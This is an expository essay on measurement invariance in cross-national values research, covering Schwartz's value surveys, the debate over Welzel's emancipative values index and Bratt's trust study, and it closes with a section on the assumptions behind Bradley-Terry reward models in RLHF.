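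The European Social Survey's original portraits were written in American English. According to GESIS, each national team translated them into every language that at least 5 per cent of the population speaks as a first language. Using two rounds of the survey, Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010) found in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?* that value scores are more comparable between countries that share a language. Translation probably explains part of this, but such countries often share other things too, such as schooling or history.

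Answering habits can also differ by culture. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, think that habits such as agreeing readily or trying to make a good impression may rule out scalar invariance in most surveys. Questionnaire layout can matter too. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies in which the same questions failed the metric and scalar tests because some people answered on a five-point scale and others on a seven- or eleven-point scale.

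### How researchers test for invariance

Most researchers use multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the reflective model to all the countries at once, in three versions. The first fixes only which questions belong to which value, and lets each country have its own loadings and intercepts. The second makes the loadings equal across countries, and the third also makes the intercepts equal. Each added constraint makes the model fit the data worse, and the researcher has to decide how much worse is acceptable.

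A chi-square test can compare the versions, but in a large sample it rejects invariance over trivial differences. Many researchers instead use cut-offs that the methodologist F. F. Chen derived from simulations in 2007. The main one is that the comparative fit index (CFI) should fall by no more than .01 at each step. The CFI normally runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model fits than one in which the questions are unrelated. Chen added limits on the rise in two measures of misfit: .015 for the RMSEA, or .03 (metric) and .01 (scalar) for the SRMR.

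A questionnaire can pass the scalar test and still give biased averages. Suppose three questions measure a value, each with a loading of 0.8, and all three intercepts are 0.4 higher in country B than in country A. A model with equal intercepts will fit these data perfectly if it puts B's latent mean 0.5 higher, because 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4. The researcher would report a difference in values that doesn't exist. The test can detect only bias that differs between questions. Centring helps if people in B rate every value higher, but it won't remove the effect of a strong word for "tradition" that appears in all the tradition questions and nowhere else.

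A failed test means that some intercepts differ between countries, but we can't tell from the drop in fit how far off the country averages are, or whether correcting them would change the ranking of countries.

### Looser tests

Exact equality is a lot to ask of dozens of countries, so methodologists have developed three ways of relaxing it.

Partial invariance, the oldest option, requires equal loadings and intercepts across countries for at least two of a value's questions. Simulation studies have conflicting results on whether two are enough. The 21-item questionnaire gains little from this option because it has only two questions for most values.

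Partial invariance also requires a judgement about which questions to trust. Suppose three questions measure a value, each with a loading of 1, and country B's averages are higher than country A's by 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Two explanations fit these data equally well. People in B may care more about the value, by 0.4, and the third question is biased downwards in B. Or they may care no more than people in A, and the first two questions are biased upwards in B.

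A newer method, alignment, makes this choice automatically. It starts from the configural model and sets the countries' means and variances so that as few loadings and intercepts as possible differ. In the example, it would put the true difference at 0.4, because that leaves one odd question instead of two. That estimate would be wrong if a translator had used the same strong word in the first two questions. Leitgöb and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that alignment works when fewer than 20 per cent of the loadings and intercepts differ, although it has also done well in simulations where half of them did. *How to Obtain Comparable Measures for Cross-National Comparisons* applies alignment to seven rounds of the European Social Survey to estimate the "most trustworthy" national means for human values.

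The third method, Bayesian approximate invariance, lets every loading and intercept differ a little between countries. The researcher specifies in advance that these differences average zero and have a small variance, often .01, and then checks whether the data are compatible with this. A variance of .01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95 per cent of the differences should be smaller than 0.2 points. The middle half of Schwartz and Cieciuch's groups typically spans a third of a point, so a difference of 0.2 on a single question isn't negligible. Averaging three questions helps if their differences are independent, because the mean difference will usually be within about 0.11 points of zero. But Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution when the differences are large or systematic, and note that the choice of variance can affect how countries rank even when the model seems to fit well.

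### The 21 questions of the European Social Survey

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz tested the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire in 20 countries for *Bringing values back in* (2008). They couldn't tell all ten values apart, so they merged some neighbouring pairs to leave seven. Configural and metric invariance held across all the countries, but scalar invariance held only within smaller sets of countries. Researchers could therefore compare how strongly conservative values go with opposition to immigration in different countries, but they couldn't rank all 20 countries by how conservative their people are.

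*A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) found that neither configural nor metric invariance held across 25 countries in the next round of the survey. When Davidov reduced the set to 14 countries, the same seven values again had metric invariance.

He had more success comparing each country with itself. In each of 19 countries, scalar invariance held between the first round and the second, about two years later. That makes trends safer to study than levels. If α₁ and α₂ are a country's latent means in the two rounds and its intercept stays the same, the change in its average answer is

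(τ + λα₂) − (τ + λα₁) = λ(α₂ − α₁)

and the intercept drops out. If the loadings are also equal across countries, researchers can say that tradition declined faster in one country than in another without knowing which of them cares about it more.

Zercher and colleagues tested whether the three questions on universalism were invariant across both time and countries. They treated 15 countries in each of six rounds as 90 separate groups, with 173,071 respondents in all. From the same data, they could compare the means of 37 groups under the exact test and 73 under the Bayesian test. The Bayesian test allows small differences in intercepts, so the larger figure can be trusted only if those differences are harmless.

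### Nineteen values in eight countries

Asking more questions about each value seems to make surveys more comparable across countries. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, cite an earlier comparison of Poland and Germany in which the 40-item questionnaire had scalar invariance for every value except stimulation. They attribute the questionnaire's advantage over the 21-item version to its larger number of questions, which makes it easier to find two that work the same way across countries.

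Their own study used the first version of the 57-item questionnaire. About 3,000 people in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland had completed it, many of them students. The team dropped nine questions that had measured their intended values poorly in earlier work.

An exact test of the same data had found metric invariance for almost all of the 19 values, and Cieciuch and colleagues summarize it as finding scalar invariance for 10 of them. Their value-by-value results are more mixed, with full or partial scalar invariance in all eight countries for only five values (both kinds of self-direction, stimulation, societal security and the caring form of benevolence). Scalar invariance held at least partially in six or seven countries for another seven values, and in no country for the remaining seven, including tradition, humility, face and both kinds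 of conformity. Comparisons of how traditional or conformist two nations are would therefore have been among the least justified.

The Bayesian test gave a much more favourable result. With the variance limit set at .01, 16 of the 19 values passed. Stimulation, achievement and humility failed, but passed when the team raised the limit to .02. Cieciuch and colleagues conclude that approximate scalar invariance held for all 19 values, but acknowledge that nobody yet knew how much variance was too much. Their conclusion is weaker for the three values that passed only at the higher limit.

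Stimulation passed the exact test in full in all eight countries, yet it failed the first version of the supposedly more lenient test. The two methods use different measures of fit, so whether a value passes can depend on the measure as well as on how much the countries differ.

### Nineteen values in 49 groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the largest test, using the final version of the 57-item questionnaire, the PVQ-RR. It covered 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, who answered in 32 languages. Most of the cultural groups were countries, but some countries contributed more than one, such as Jewish and Arab Israelis. Three values lie on the borders between higher-order groups of values, so the researchers assigned each to the neighbouring group it correlated with more strongly. They then analysed each higher-order group separately.

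| Higher-order group | Narrow values | CFI, configural | CFI, metric | CFI, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence, with humility | 6 | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change, with hedonism | 4 | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation, with face | 6 | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | .941 | .923 | .803 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that the first three sets, which contain 16 of the 19 values, have configural and metric invariance across all 49 groups. The drop for openness to change is .011, which exceeds the cut-off by too little to matter much.

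Self-enhancement, however, failed even at the configural level, with an RMSEA of .088 against a limit of .08. The fit improved when the researchers allowed correlated errors between two pairs of similarly worded questions, such as those about having ambitions and being successful. They describe the revised model as nearly acceptable at the metric level, but its CFI still fell by .021, about twice the cut-off.

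Schwartz and Cieciuch also noticed that the self-enhancement model fitted better in more developed societies. Its comparative fit index (CFI) correlated at .55 with the Human Development Index, and the fit was worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arab Israelis. They suggest that where life is less secure, people have less reason to distinguish between success, wealth and control over others. If so, the questions work as intended but the values are less distinct there. The result could also come from translation, or from people perhaps being less familiar with such questionnaires in poorer countries.

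No set came close to scalar invariance. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI by .068 to .120, roughly seven to twelve times the cut-off. Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected failure with so many groups, and didn't test for partial invariance. They think smaller sets of countries may well pass, as the eight countries in the earlier study did.

Even equal intercepts wouldn't have justified ranking the nations, because most of the samples were convenience samples. The average respondent was 19 in Costa Rica and nearly 46 in South Africa, so a difference between the two countries' scores could reflect age as easily as nationality.

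### Why the circle can recur when averages aren't comparable

The same study found strong support for Schwartz's circle. When the researchers combined the 49 groups with equal weight and mapped the nineteen values, all nineteen appeared in the predicted order. They then rotated each group's map to match the combined one as closely as possible and measured the agreement with Tucker's phi, which is 1 for a perfect match. On the map's first dimension, phi was above .90 in all 49 groups. On the second, it was above .90 in 40 groups and below .85 only in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines.

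The rotation biases the comparison towards agreement, as does the fact that each group had contributed a little to the map it was compared with. With 49 groups the second bias must be small, and a very different structure would probably still have shown up.

This success is compatible with the failure of scalar invariance because the circle doesn't depend on the intercepts. For two questions about different values, with independent errors,

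Cov(x_j, x_k) = λ_jλ_k Cov(η_j, η_k)

and τ doesn't appear. If everyone in one country gave an answer 0.4 points higher to a question about tradition, the country's average would rise, but the question would correlate with the others exactly as before. Evidence for the circle is therefore evidence about which values go together, and it gives no support to a league table of nations.

Schwartz and Cieciuch also hold that metric invariance allows researchers to compare value hierarchies, the order of importance of values within each group. That seems doubtful, because the order depends on the averages, which depend on the intercepts. In their results, societal security ranks seventh when the nineteen values are ordered by their median across the 49 groups, but an intercept bias of 0.4 would move it to third. Broad contrasts are safer because they would take a much larger bias to reverse. At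 the median, caring for people close to oneself scores more than two points above either kind of power, and a bias of that size is hard to imagine.

### The circle in China

In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) translated the PVQ-RR into Chinese and collected 9,590 responses from people aged 11 to 60. They tested invariance between groups within China, but not between China and other countries.

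Men and women passed the tests at all three levels, so researchers can compare their averages. The seven age groups passed the metric test, although self-enhancement slightly exceeded the limit, but they failed the scalar test. Making the intercepts equal across ages lowered the CFI by .024 to .032. These drops are less than half as large as those across Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, though comparing seven groups with 49 is necessarily rough. Even within one country, then, a gap between the average scores of the young and the old may partly reflect differences in how they respond to the questions rather than in their values.

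The four higher-order groups formed the expected oppositions on the Chinese map, but some narrow values were out of place. The dependability form of benevolence lay between self-enhancement and conservation, on the opposite side from the caring form. Wang and colleagues suggest that in China being trustworthy is both a social duty and a condition of success. They add that the smaller Chinese sample in Schwartz and Cieciuch's study had a similar result, which makes a sampling accident less likely. But the three dependability questions had a low alpha (.55), so they may not measure one thing well.

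Both security values lay close to universalism. Wang and colleagues consider this distinctive and link it to Chinese collectivism, in which a person's safety is closely tied to the community's. The pattern also appears outside China, at least for societal security. When Schwartz and Cieciuch combined all 49 groups, societal security correlated more positively with universalism than the theory predicts. They explained this by the concern for the wider society that the two values share.

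Societal security was also the most important value in the Chinese sample as a whole. The team contrasts this with other cultures, where benevolence usually comes first, and attributes the difference to patriotism and the state's response to COVID-19. Comparing value hierarchies across cultures requires comparable intercepts, which nobody has established. At the median of the 49 groups, caring scores nearly half a point higher than societal security, so a bias in the intercepts would have to be fairly large to reverse that order by itself. The difference may also come from the sample, since well over half of those who reported their age and gender were between 11 and 17, and the schoolchildren completed the questionnaire in class.

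### The new European scale

The European Social Survey's new 20-item scale removes some known sources of bias, including the two-sentence portrait. Leitgöb and colleagues report experiments in which double-barrelled questions led to strong violations of metric and scalar invariance. Translators also received detailed notes. For example, Sommer and colleagues report that "the state" in one security question means the country where the respondent lives, after refugees had asked which state to think of. *Questionnaire design of the revised Human Values Scale for cross-cultural surveys* (Hanson, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) describes an instruction to keep the word "power" out of the question about being wealthy, even though power is the value it measures. In the interviews, some non-native speakers of German had trouble with the German word for "humiliated".

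The revision also breaks the survey's time series. Sommer and colleagues warn that old and new scores aren't directly comparable, although they expect the relative importance of the values to stay much the same. The survey is also replacing interviews with self-completed questionnaires. In one experiment that Leitgöb and colleagues describe, invariance held among self-completed formats but not between those and interviews. If a country's average for security rises between the old rounds and the new, researchers won't be able to tell how much of the rise comes from the wording, the format or the respondents.

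Sommer and colleagues postponed testing the new scale's invariance until the data were available. The tests will have to concentrate on broad groups of values. The scale has 20 questions for nineteen values, so every narrow value except achievement has only one question, with no other to check it against. Even among the original ten values, stimulation, hedonism and tradition have one question each. If one country's translation used a stronger word in one of these questions, the results would look the same as if people there held the value more strongly.

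## Is a nation's value score a trait behind the answers or a sum of them?

Invariance tests assume that a value causes people's answers. If a nation's score is instead a total, like a patient's weekly alcohol intake, its parts needn't correlate in the same way everywhere, and a failed test may not matter. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2012, mostly over the index of emancipative values. Even if the score is a total, each answer must still count for the same amount in every country.

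### Twelve questions about freedom

The political scientist Christian Welzel built the index from World Values Survey questions. It is meant to measure how strongly people want authority over their own lives and how far they grant others the same.

| Component | What the three items ask |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether independence and imagination are desirable qualities in children, and obedience is not |
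| Choice | How acceptable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are |
| Equality | Whether the respondent rejects the views that education matters more for boys, that men should come first when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders |
| Voice | How much priority to give to free speech, to more say in government decisions, and to more say at work and in the community |

Welzel averages the items with equal weights, and a country's score is the average for its respondents. The index belongs to a family of measures that began with Inglehart's postmaterialism scale. They are all based on the theory that as economic development frees people from worries about survival, they come to value freedom more and then press for democracy.

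Most of the twelve items measure attitudes to specific things, such as divorce or women in politics. Inferring that people who give liberal answers share a general value is a further step.

### The index fails the weakest test

In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested several value scales from the World Values Survey, using data from 1981 to 2014. Sokolov (2018) reports in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that they concluded the scales are mostly not comparable between countries, except among a few Western post-industrial ones. But their test of emancipative values left out one of the twelve items and covered only four of the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world, three of them represented by a single country each.

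Sokolov extended the test to all ten zones, using the 2010–2014 survey round. The index failed even configural invariance, which requires only that the same questions measure the same thing everywhere. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, below .3 or not significantly different from zero. The pattern of loadings also differed among the three zones that contain the most developed nations, so the failure wasn't confined to poor countries.

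In a supplementary analysis, Sokolov pooled data from more than 300,000 people in 99 countries. One measure of fit was good and another was mediocre, and nearly all the loadings for voice were below .5. The loadings may be low partly because respondents rank the voice goals. Someone who ranks free speech first can't also rank a say in government first, which lowers the correlation between the two goals regardless of what people want.

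Choice was the exception. Its three items, on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, had high loadings in all ten zones and passed the Bayesian approximate test at the metric and scalar levels across all the surveyed countries. Sokolov therefore recommends choice as the best available measure for comparing countries. The result supports comparing national views on these three topics, as long as the small differences the test permits are harmless. It is weaker evidence that these views express a general wish for freedom, since religious teaching on sex and marriage could also make the three answers go together.

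### Welzel and Inglehart's defence

Welzel and Inglehart had themselves reported that the items correlate only weakly within many countries. They argued in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), their reply to Alemán and Woods, that these correlations are the wrong thing to test.

Welzel and Inglehart begin with the purpose of the index, which is to describe societies. A psychologist who wants to score each person on a trait needs that person's answers to agree with one another. But Welzel and Inglehart hold that culture takes shape in groups, so a pattern of values can exist in a country even if it's hard to find in individual citizens.

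Averages are also more accurate than single answers. If the random error in one person's answer has a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the average of 1,500 people's answers has a standard deviation of only about 0.05. The components of the index correlate far more strongly across countries than across individuals. Welzel and Inglehart attribute the difference to the random error that averaging removes, so they consider the national pattern more reliable than the individual one.

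They also call the index "combinatory", their word for formative. It adds up a country's performance in several areas of freedom that are meant to be different. Welzel explained the consequence in a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. Suppose two countries both score .6, one because its people accept divorce and homosexuality, the other because its people support women's equality and free speech. If the two countries' democracies are equally effective, the two mixtures can substitute for each other. Welzel calls this "compositional substitutability", and would count measures as equivalent whenever they produce the same outcomes.

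The last argument is that meaningless scores would be unlikely to predict so much. Across about 100 countries with more than 90 per cent of the world's population, Welzel and Inglehart report that their value measures explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in several dozen indicators of development, cultural heritage and institutional performance. They also find that the components of these measures correlate more strongly in societies with more advanced technology and knowledge. They conclude that weak correlations elsewhere reflect differences between societies, not a fault in the questions.

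The methodologist Maksim Rudnev objected that this reasoning lets a researcher declare that a concept exists and then blame any inconsistency on the respondents. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) calls the approach "authoritarian". Welzel replied that by this argument medicine could not define health. His reply is fair if the index is meant to measure countries against a standard the researcher sets, because a doctor may define a healthy blood pressure without consulting the patient. But that definition doesn't tell the doctor what the patient cares about. *Can We Compare Solidarity Across Europe?* prefers reflective models of values because a formative index emphasizes the researcher's idea of a value and neglects the respondents' own.

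Welzel and Inglehart concede part of this. They write that a low score reveals how "little appeal emancipatory ideals have in a society", and that whether its people want to be judged by those ideals is a different question. Sokolov calls this normative measurement. Like the Human Development Index, the score then measures how far a country is from a goal that someone else has chosen. Such an index can be useful without any trait behind it, but then it can't be evidence that the trait exists.

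### Why averages agree when people don't

Averaging answers within a country removes both random error and real differences between people, and either could help explain the gap between the national and individual correlations.

Suppose that, within every country, people's views on raising children are uncorrelated with their views on divorce, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the national averages of the two each have a standard deviation of .3 and that the correlation between them is 1. Across all individuals, the correlation is then .09/1.09, or about .08, even though nobody has made any error in answering.

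In a world like this, Welzel and Inglehart would be right that the components go together only between countries. But calling the score a trait that some nations' people have more of would be misleading, because people who cared about one freedom would be no more likely than their neighbours to care about another. The components might go together between countries only because wealth or secularization affects them all.

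Sokolov objects that the theory itself depends on individuals. Inglehart and Welzel say that development leads to democracy only by changing how people act, so the people who act must hold the values. This counts against the idea that the values exist only at the national level. The objection is less damaging to the index, because people can join the same democratic movement to seek different freedoms, such as free speech or the right to divorce.

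### Errors that a whole country shares

Sokolov's more serious objection concerns errors that averaging leaves in place. He splits each answer into three parts:

answer = true view + country error + personal error

The personal errors average out over many respondents. The country error, which works like a biased intercept, is the same for everyone in the country, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Suppose people in two countries are equally favourable to something, with an accurate average of 3.5 on a four-point scale in both. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the measured averages could approach 4 and 3. Sokolov acknowledges that actual differences in answering style are often small.

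Country errors can also create correlations between averages. Let s be the share of the variation in national averages that comes from true views, and suppose it is the same for two questions. If the errors are unrelated to the true views, then

observed correlation = s × true correlation + (1 − s) × correlation between the errors

With s at two-thirds, a true correlation of .3 and an error correlation of .9 give an observed correlation of .5. If the errors are uncorrelated, the observed correlation is .2. Under the formula, errors raise the correlation only when they correlate more strongly than the true views do, although Sokolov writes that errors of this kind always raise it. He expects that errors usually will correlate more strongly, since one answering habit can affect many questions. In his simulation, country error easily doubled the correlation.

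The effect was smaller in real data. National averages on choice correlated at –.499 with the share of people willing to fight for their country. When Sokolov replaced the averages with scores corrected for measurement error, the correlation weakened to –.443. He doesn't consider this drop of about 11 per cent critical (he gives it as 13, which is the drop as a share of the smaller figure). He suspects that the other three components are worse, but they fail configural invariance, so he has no model for correcting them and their share of the error is unknown.

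The same correction lowered the correlation between choice and an index of effective democracy from .809 to .701. Shared answering habits can't fully explain this drop, because the democracy index doesn't come from the survey's answers. The country errors may be related to democracy, for example if people in democracies feel freer to tell an interviewer that they accept homosexuality. Or the correction may have removed some real differences between countries along with the error.

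Sokolov's later lecture slides, *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys* (2021), are more favourable to Welzel and Inglehart on this point. If an error in a country's score is unrelated to the outcome, it weakens the estimated effect of a value. Published effects of national values would then be too small more often than too large, although errors related to the outcome can still bias them in either direction.

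### The missing component

Welzel had already called the index formative in 2012, in an exchange with two critics, Bomhoff and Gu. But according to Rudnev, he also defended it there by comparing its loadings across cultural zones, which Rudnev considers incompatible with a formative model. Sokolov argues that the index is reflective, whatever its users call it. He imagines that the next survey leaves out all the questions on one component, such as equality. Judging by how researchers use the index, he thinks they could still estimate a country's equality score from the other nine items, and the shortened index would still be related to democracy in the same direction. He concludes that the components are interchangeable signs of an underlying trait.

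The thought experiment doesn't establish this, because the components of a formative model can be correlated. If towns that drink a lot of beer also drink a lot of wine, a doctor can guess a town's wine consumption from its beer consumption, but the wine is still a separate part of the total. Sokolov's own tests also show that the items correlate differently in different zones, so guessing one item from another would be least reliable in some of the places where researchers most needed to do it.

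By 2021 he had found a measure for which the formative model seemed more plausible. The World Values Survey asks people how essential various things are to democracy, and three of these are authoritarian: religious authorities interpreting the laws, the army taking over when the government is incompetent, and people obeying their rulers. Across 60 countries, these three items failed configural invariance. But a person can confuse democracy with military rule without also confusing it with theocracy, and making both mistakes shows a greater misunderstanding than making one.

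The mistakes also seem to have different causes. A country's average religiosity explained 53 per cent of the variation in the religious item, while a measure of state repression explained 64 per cent of the variation in the army item. A national habit of agreeing with statements explained only 26 and 20 per cent, respectively. The total of these mistakes makes sense as a count of misunderstandings, even if no common trait causes them. It is harder to say what the total of the emancipative items counts, unless we accept Welzel's definition of emancipation.

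### Does the total explain more than its parts?

If different mixtures of the components can replace one another, each component should relate similarly to the outcome. Sokolov checked this with data from the 2010–2014 survey round. Effective democracy correlated at .830 with the whole index and, among the components, at .809 with choice, .730 with equality, .579 with voice and .568 with autonomy.

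When Sokolov put voice into a regression with either choice or equality, voice no longer had a significant effect. Choice and equality together explained 66.1 per cent of the variation in democracy, almost as much as the 68.5 per cent explained by the full index. He concludes that these two are probably the only components that matter for democracy.

Welzel and Inglehart can point out that the index still does better than any single component, here and for every outcome in a table in Welzel's 2013 book. Sokolov's explanation is that any score based on more questions is more stable. The regressions also can't separate the components precisely, because there are only 60 countries and the components overlap heavily.

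Even so, the result makes the index hard to treat as a cause. Equal weights imply that a rise in voice does as much for democracy as an equal rise in choice. In Sokolov's regressions, a country that gained on voice exactly what it lost on choice would keep the same total but have a lower predicted level of democracy. VanderWeele found the same problem in the index of social integration, where attendance at religious services accounted for nearly all the association with heart disease.

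A middling score is also hard to interpret. Rudnev notes that a score of .5 could come from tolerance, from the importance of independence, or from a moderate level of both. A reader would learn more about what people in a country value from four separate scores than from their average.

### Can a short answer scale cause non-invariance?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) added a mathematical argument to the defense in *Non-invariance?*. They hold that critics have overstated the problem and misunderstood its causes. When nearly everyone in a country chooses the same end of an answer scale, the answers vary little, which limits how strongly they can correlate.

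Suppose that 50 per cent of people in a country agree with one yes/no question and 95 per cent agree with another. The correlation between the answers is highest if everyone who agrees with the first also agrees with the second, so that 50 per cent agree with both. The covariance is then .50 − (.50 × .95), or .025. The standard deviations are .50 and .218, so the correlation is .025/(.50 × .218), or .23. In a country where 50 per cent agree with each question, the correlation could be as high as 1. Since loadings depend on correlations, the two countries could fail an invariance test even if the same value caused the answers in the same way.

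Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this. These models assume that each answer reflects an underlying leaning that can take any value, and that a person agrees once the leaning passes some threshold. In the example, the second question has a much lower threshold than the first. If the leanings behind the two questions correlated perfectly, the yes/no answers would correlate at .23, and the model could recover the perfect correlation from those answers.

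This solution is limited because only people who disagree with the second question provide information about how it relates to the first. In a sample of 1,000, that is 50 people. If everyone agrees with it, no model can recover the correlation.

Still, short scales can't fully explain Sokolov's results. Nine of the twelve items have ordered categories, and he used an estimation method designed for them. He also found negative loadings, and in a model with thresholds, a ceiling pulls a positive correlation towards zero but doesn't make it negative.

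Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert replied in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) that when countries' averages are far apart, the usual markers of non-invariance are inconclusive, especially in the standard version of the test. They also reported that in their own analysis, non-invariance did not affect how well emancipative values predicted other things. It is reasonable to call a failed test inconclusive for countries near the end of a scale. But an inconclusive test leaves open whether the questions are comparable, so Welzel and his colleagues need other evidence that they are.

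Welzel's team offers as evidence that the index is related to other facts about nations as the theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues object that those relationships depend on the scores being comparable, and give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions. They also think Welzel's team hasn't given enough theoretical reason to treat values as formative. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) take a middle position in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*. They agree that factor analysis misleads when the data violate its assumptions, but cite research on intelligence as evidence that a biased measure can also produce the relationships a theory predicts.

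National data are especially prone to this problem because many national characteristics correlate with economic development. Almost any score that is higher in rich countries will also correlate with democracy, education and health. A strong correlation with these therefore shows that a score measures something about countries, but not that it measures values.

### Do researchers need invariance at all?

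Other critics, such as Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke (2023), accept reflective models for many purposes but deny that comparisons require invariance. They argue that if one question favours Poland and another favours Germany, we can still average over both, much as a medical trial reports the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others. They are wary of partial invariance, because freeing different questions in different countries may mean comparing Poland with Germany on one set of questions and with Austria on another. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) reports that they still consider invariance tests helpful for understanding data quality.

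Their argument is convincing when the differences between questions are part of what the researcher wants to measure. For example, if Poles care more about inherited customs and Germans more about modesty, a tradition score can reasonably include both. The argument is much less convincing when a translator's choice of word raises Poland's score on a question, but the invariance test can't distinguish this case from the first.

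David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner (2024) fear that the rules penalize researchers who go to the trouble of collecting data abroad, while those who study only students at their own university never face the test. In a passage that Bratt quotes, they call the "prohibitionist tone" of the discussion unhelpful and unscientific. Their concern is a good reason not to automatically reject studies that use data from abroad, but it doesn't affect whether a given pair of averages is comparable.

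*The mismeasure of culture* (2025) traces invariance testing to concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, for instance for jobs or university places. A test used for selection should not give one group an advantage for irrelevant reasons. Researchers who compare societies, however, often want to study how a society influences people's answers.

In the article's example, people in 30 countries answered a scale of eight statements about whether their society is fair and legitimate. The countries where people most strongly rejected the statements had the least varied answers and fitted the factor model badly, as expected from the argument about short scales. The alignment method then changed the ranking drastically. Serbia and Greece moved from among the lowest to slightly above India, which had been among the highest, and the aligned scores correlated at only .44 with the original ones.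 The original scores correlated at .60 with the quality of government, and were more closely related to two of the three outside indicators than the aligned scores were. The researchers conclude that alignment had removed real differences between societies.

*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the article, tested this reasoning with simulated data that resembled the original study. Biased intercepts generally made the correlations with outside indicators weaker and less stable. But the bias strengthened the correlations when it ran in the same direction as the true differences, and hid them when it ran in the opposite direction. So the original scores may have correlated more strongly because they were more accurate, or because their bias happened to favour well-governed countries.

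Both articles recommend that researchers find out why a question works differently in different countries. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a question about causes. If people in two countries care equally about tradition but give different answers, something else must affect their answers, and researchers can try to identify it. It may be a translation error or a cultural difference worth studying.

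### Trust in 39 countries

In a much larger study published in December 2025, the psychologist Christopher Bratt compared simple averages with adjusted scores. He used all eleven rounds of the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2024, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Respondents answered three questions about trust in other people and three about trust in parliament, politicians and the legal system.

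For each round, Bratt calculated the countries' simple averages and compared them with scores from the alignment method. The two correlated at .994 to .999 for trust in people and at .983 to .998 for political trust. Even the average of a single question correlated at about .96 or higher with the aligned scores. The simple averages therefore described how countries differ as well as the aligned scores did, and were much easier to understand.

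Bratt doesn't recommend simple averages for every purpose. Their confidence intervals were too narrow compared with those of the aligned scores, so small differences between countries looked more certain than they should have. When he followed single countries over time, most of the correlations between simple averages and aligned scores for political trust were above .98, but the correlation was .904 for the United Kingdom and .786 for Belgium. Researchers studying the trend in Belgium would have reached noticeably different results depending on which method they used.

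Simple averages may not work as well for values as they do for trust. The trust questions fitted the factor model closely, and the questions about trust in people are nearly restatements of one another, so the method of combining them makes little difference. The emancipative items range from children's imagination to abortion, and most don't fit a common model. Simple and adjusted scores can diverge widely when a scale fits badly, as the .44 for beliefs about a fair society shows.

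High agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that either is accurate, because both use the same answers. In Bratt's data, for example, nine of the 31 countries in Round 10 replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires during the pandemic. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered in the next round, while there was no such drop in countries that kept their interviewers. People had probably given more favourable answers when an interviewer was present.

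The invariance test didn't detect the change in method in Round 10. In a comparison of 23 countries, 6.9 per cent of the loadings and intercepts for trust in people were non-invariant in that round, compared with 7.6 per cent in the round before and 11.4 per cent in the round after. The share for political trust was also lower than in either neighbouring round. When a change in method lowers all the answers by a similar amount, a factor model treats it as a real fall in trust. The simple averages had the same fault, and in Round 10 they still correlated at over .99 with the aligned scores.

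Such errors are as harmful to a total as to a trait. If a standard glass of wine is twice as large in one country as in another, counting glasses will give the wrong comparison of how much people drink, even though the total isn't meant to measure a trait. If a value score is formative, its items don't need to correlate in the same way everywhere, but a given answer must still count for the same amount in each country. Factor analysis can't check this for a formative index, so researchers need other evidence, such as interviews about how people understand a question, or experiments that change the wording or remove the interviewer. Where it is dangerous to defend homosexuality, for example, a low score on that item may come partly from fear of answering honestly, and adding the other eleven answers won't correct it.

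## What does AI training on human feedback assume it is measuring?

Developers usually fit a reward model to annotators' choices with an equation that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The equation is a reflective model, meaning that it treats the choices as imperfect signs of a single hidden quality. If annotators want different things, it still produces scores, but each score is then a total of their conflicting votes. Other training signals are totals from the start, because a developer lists the criteria and decides how much each one counts.

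### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives every reply a score r. When an annotator compares replies A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(–(r_A – r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Replies with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point wins 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 2 points wins 88 per cent. In training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is

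log(1 + exp(–(r_chosen – r_rejected)))

which is .31 if the chosen reply was ahead by 1 point and 1.31 if it was behind by 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as fitting a latent utility, and notes that comparisons identify only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities the same, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

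The equation treats a reply's score as a cause of people's choices, so a reply that gets better should win more often against every alternative. It has no term for the person choosing, so everything else that affects a choice, from a careless click to a difference in taste, counts as noise. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B. The fitted gap between the two scores is about 0.85, whether each annotator would choose A 70 per cent of the time, or 70 would always choose A and 30 would always choose B. Converse and Achen disagreed about much the same ambiguity in policy surveys.

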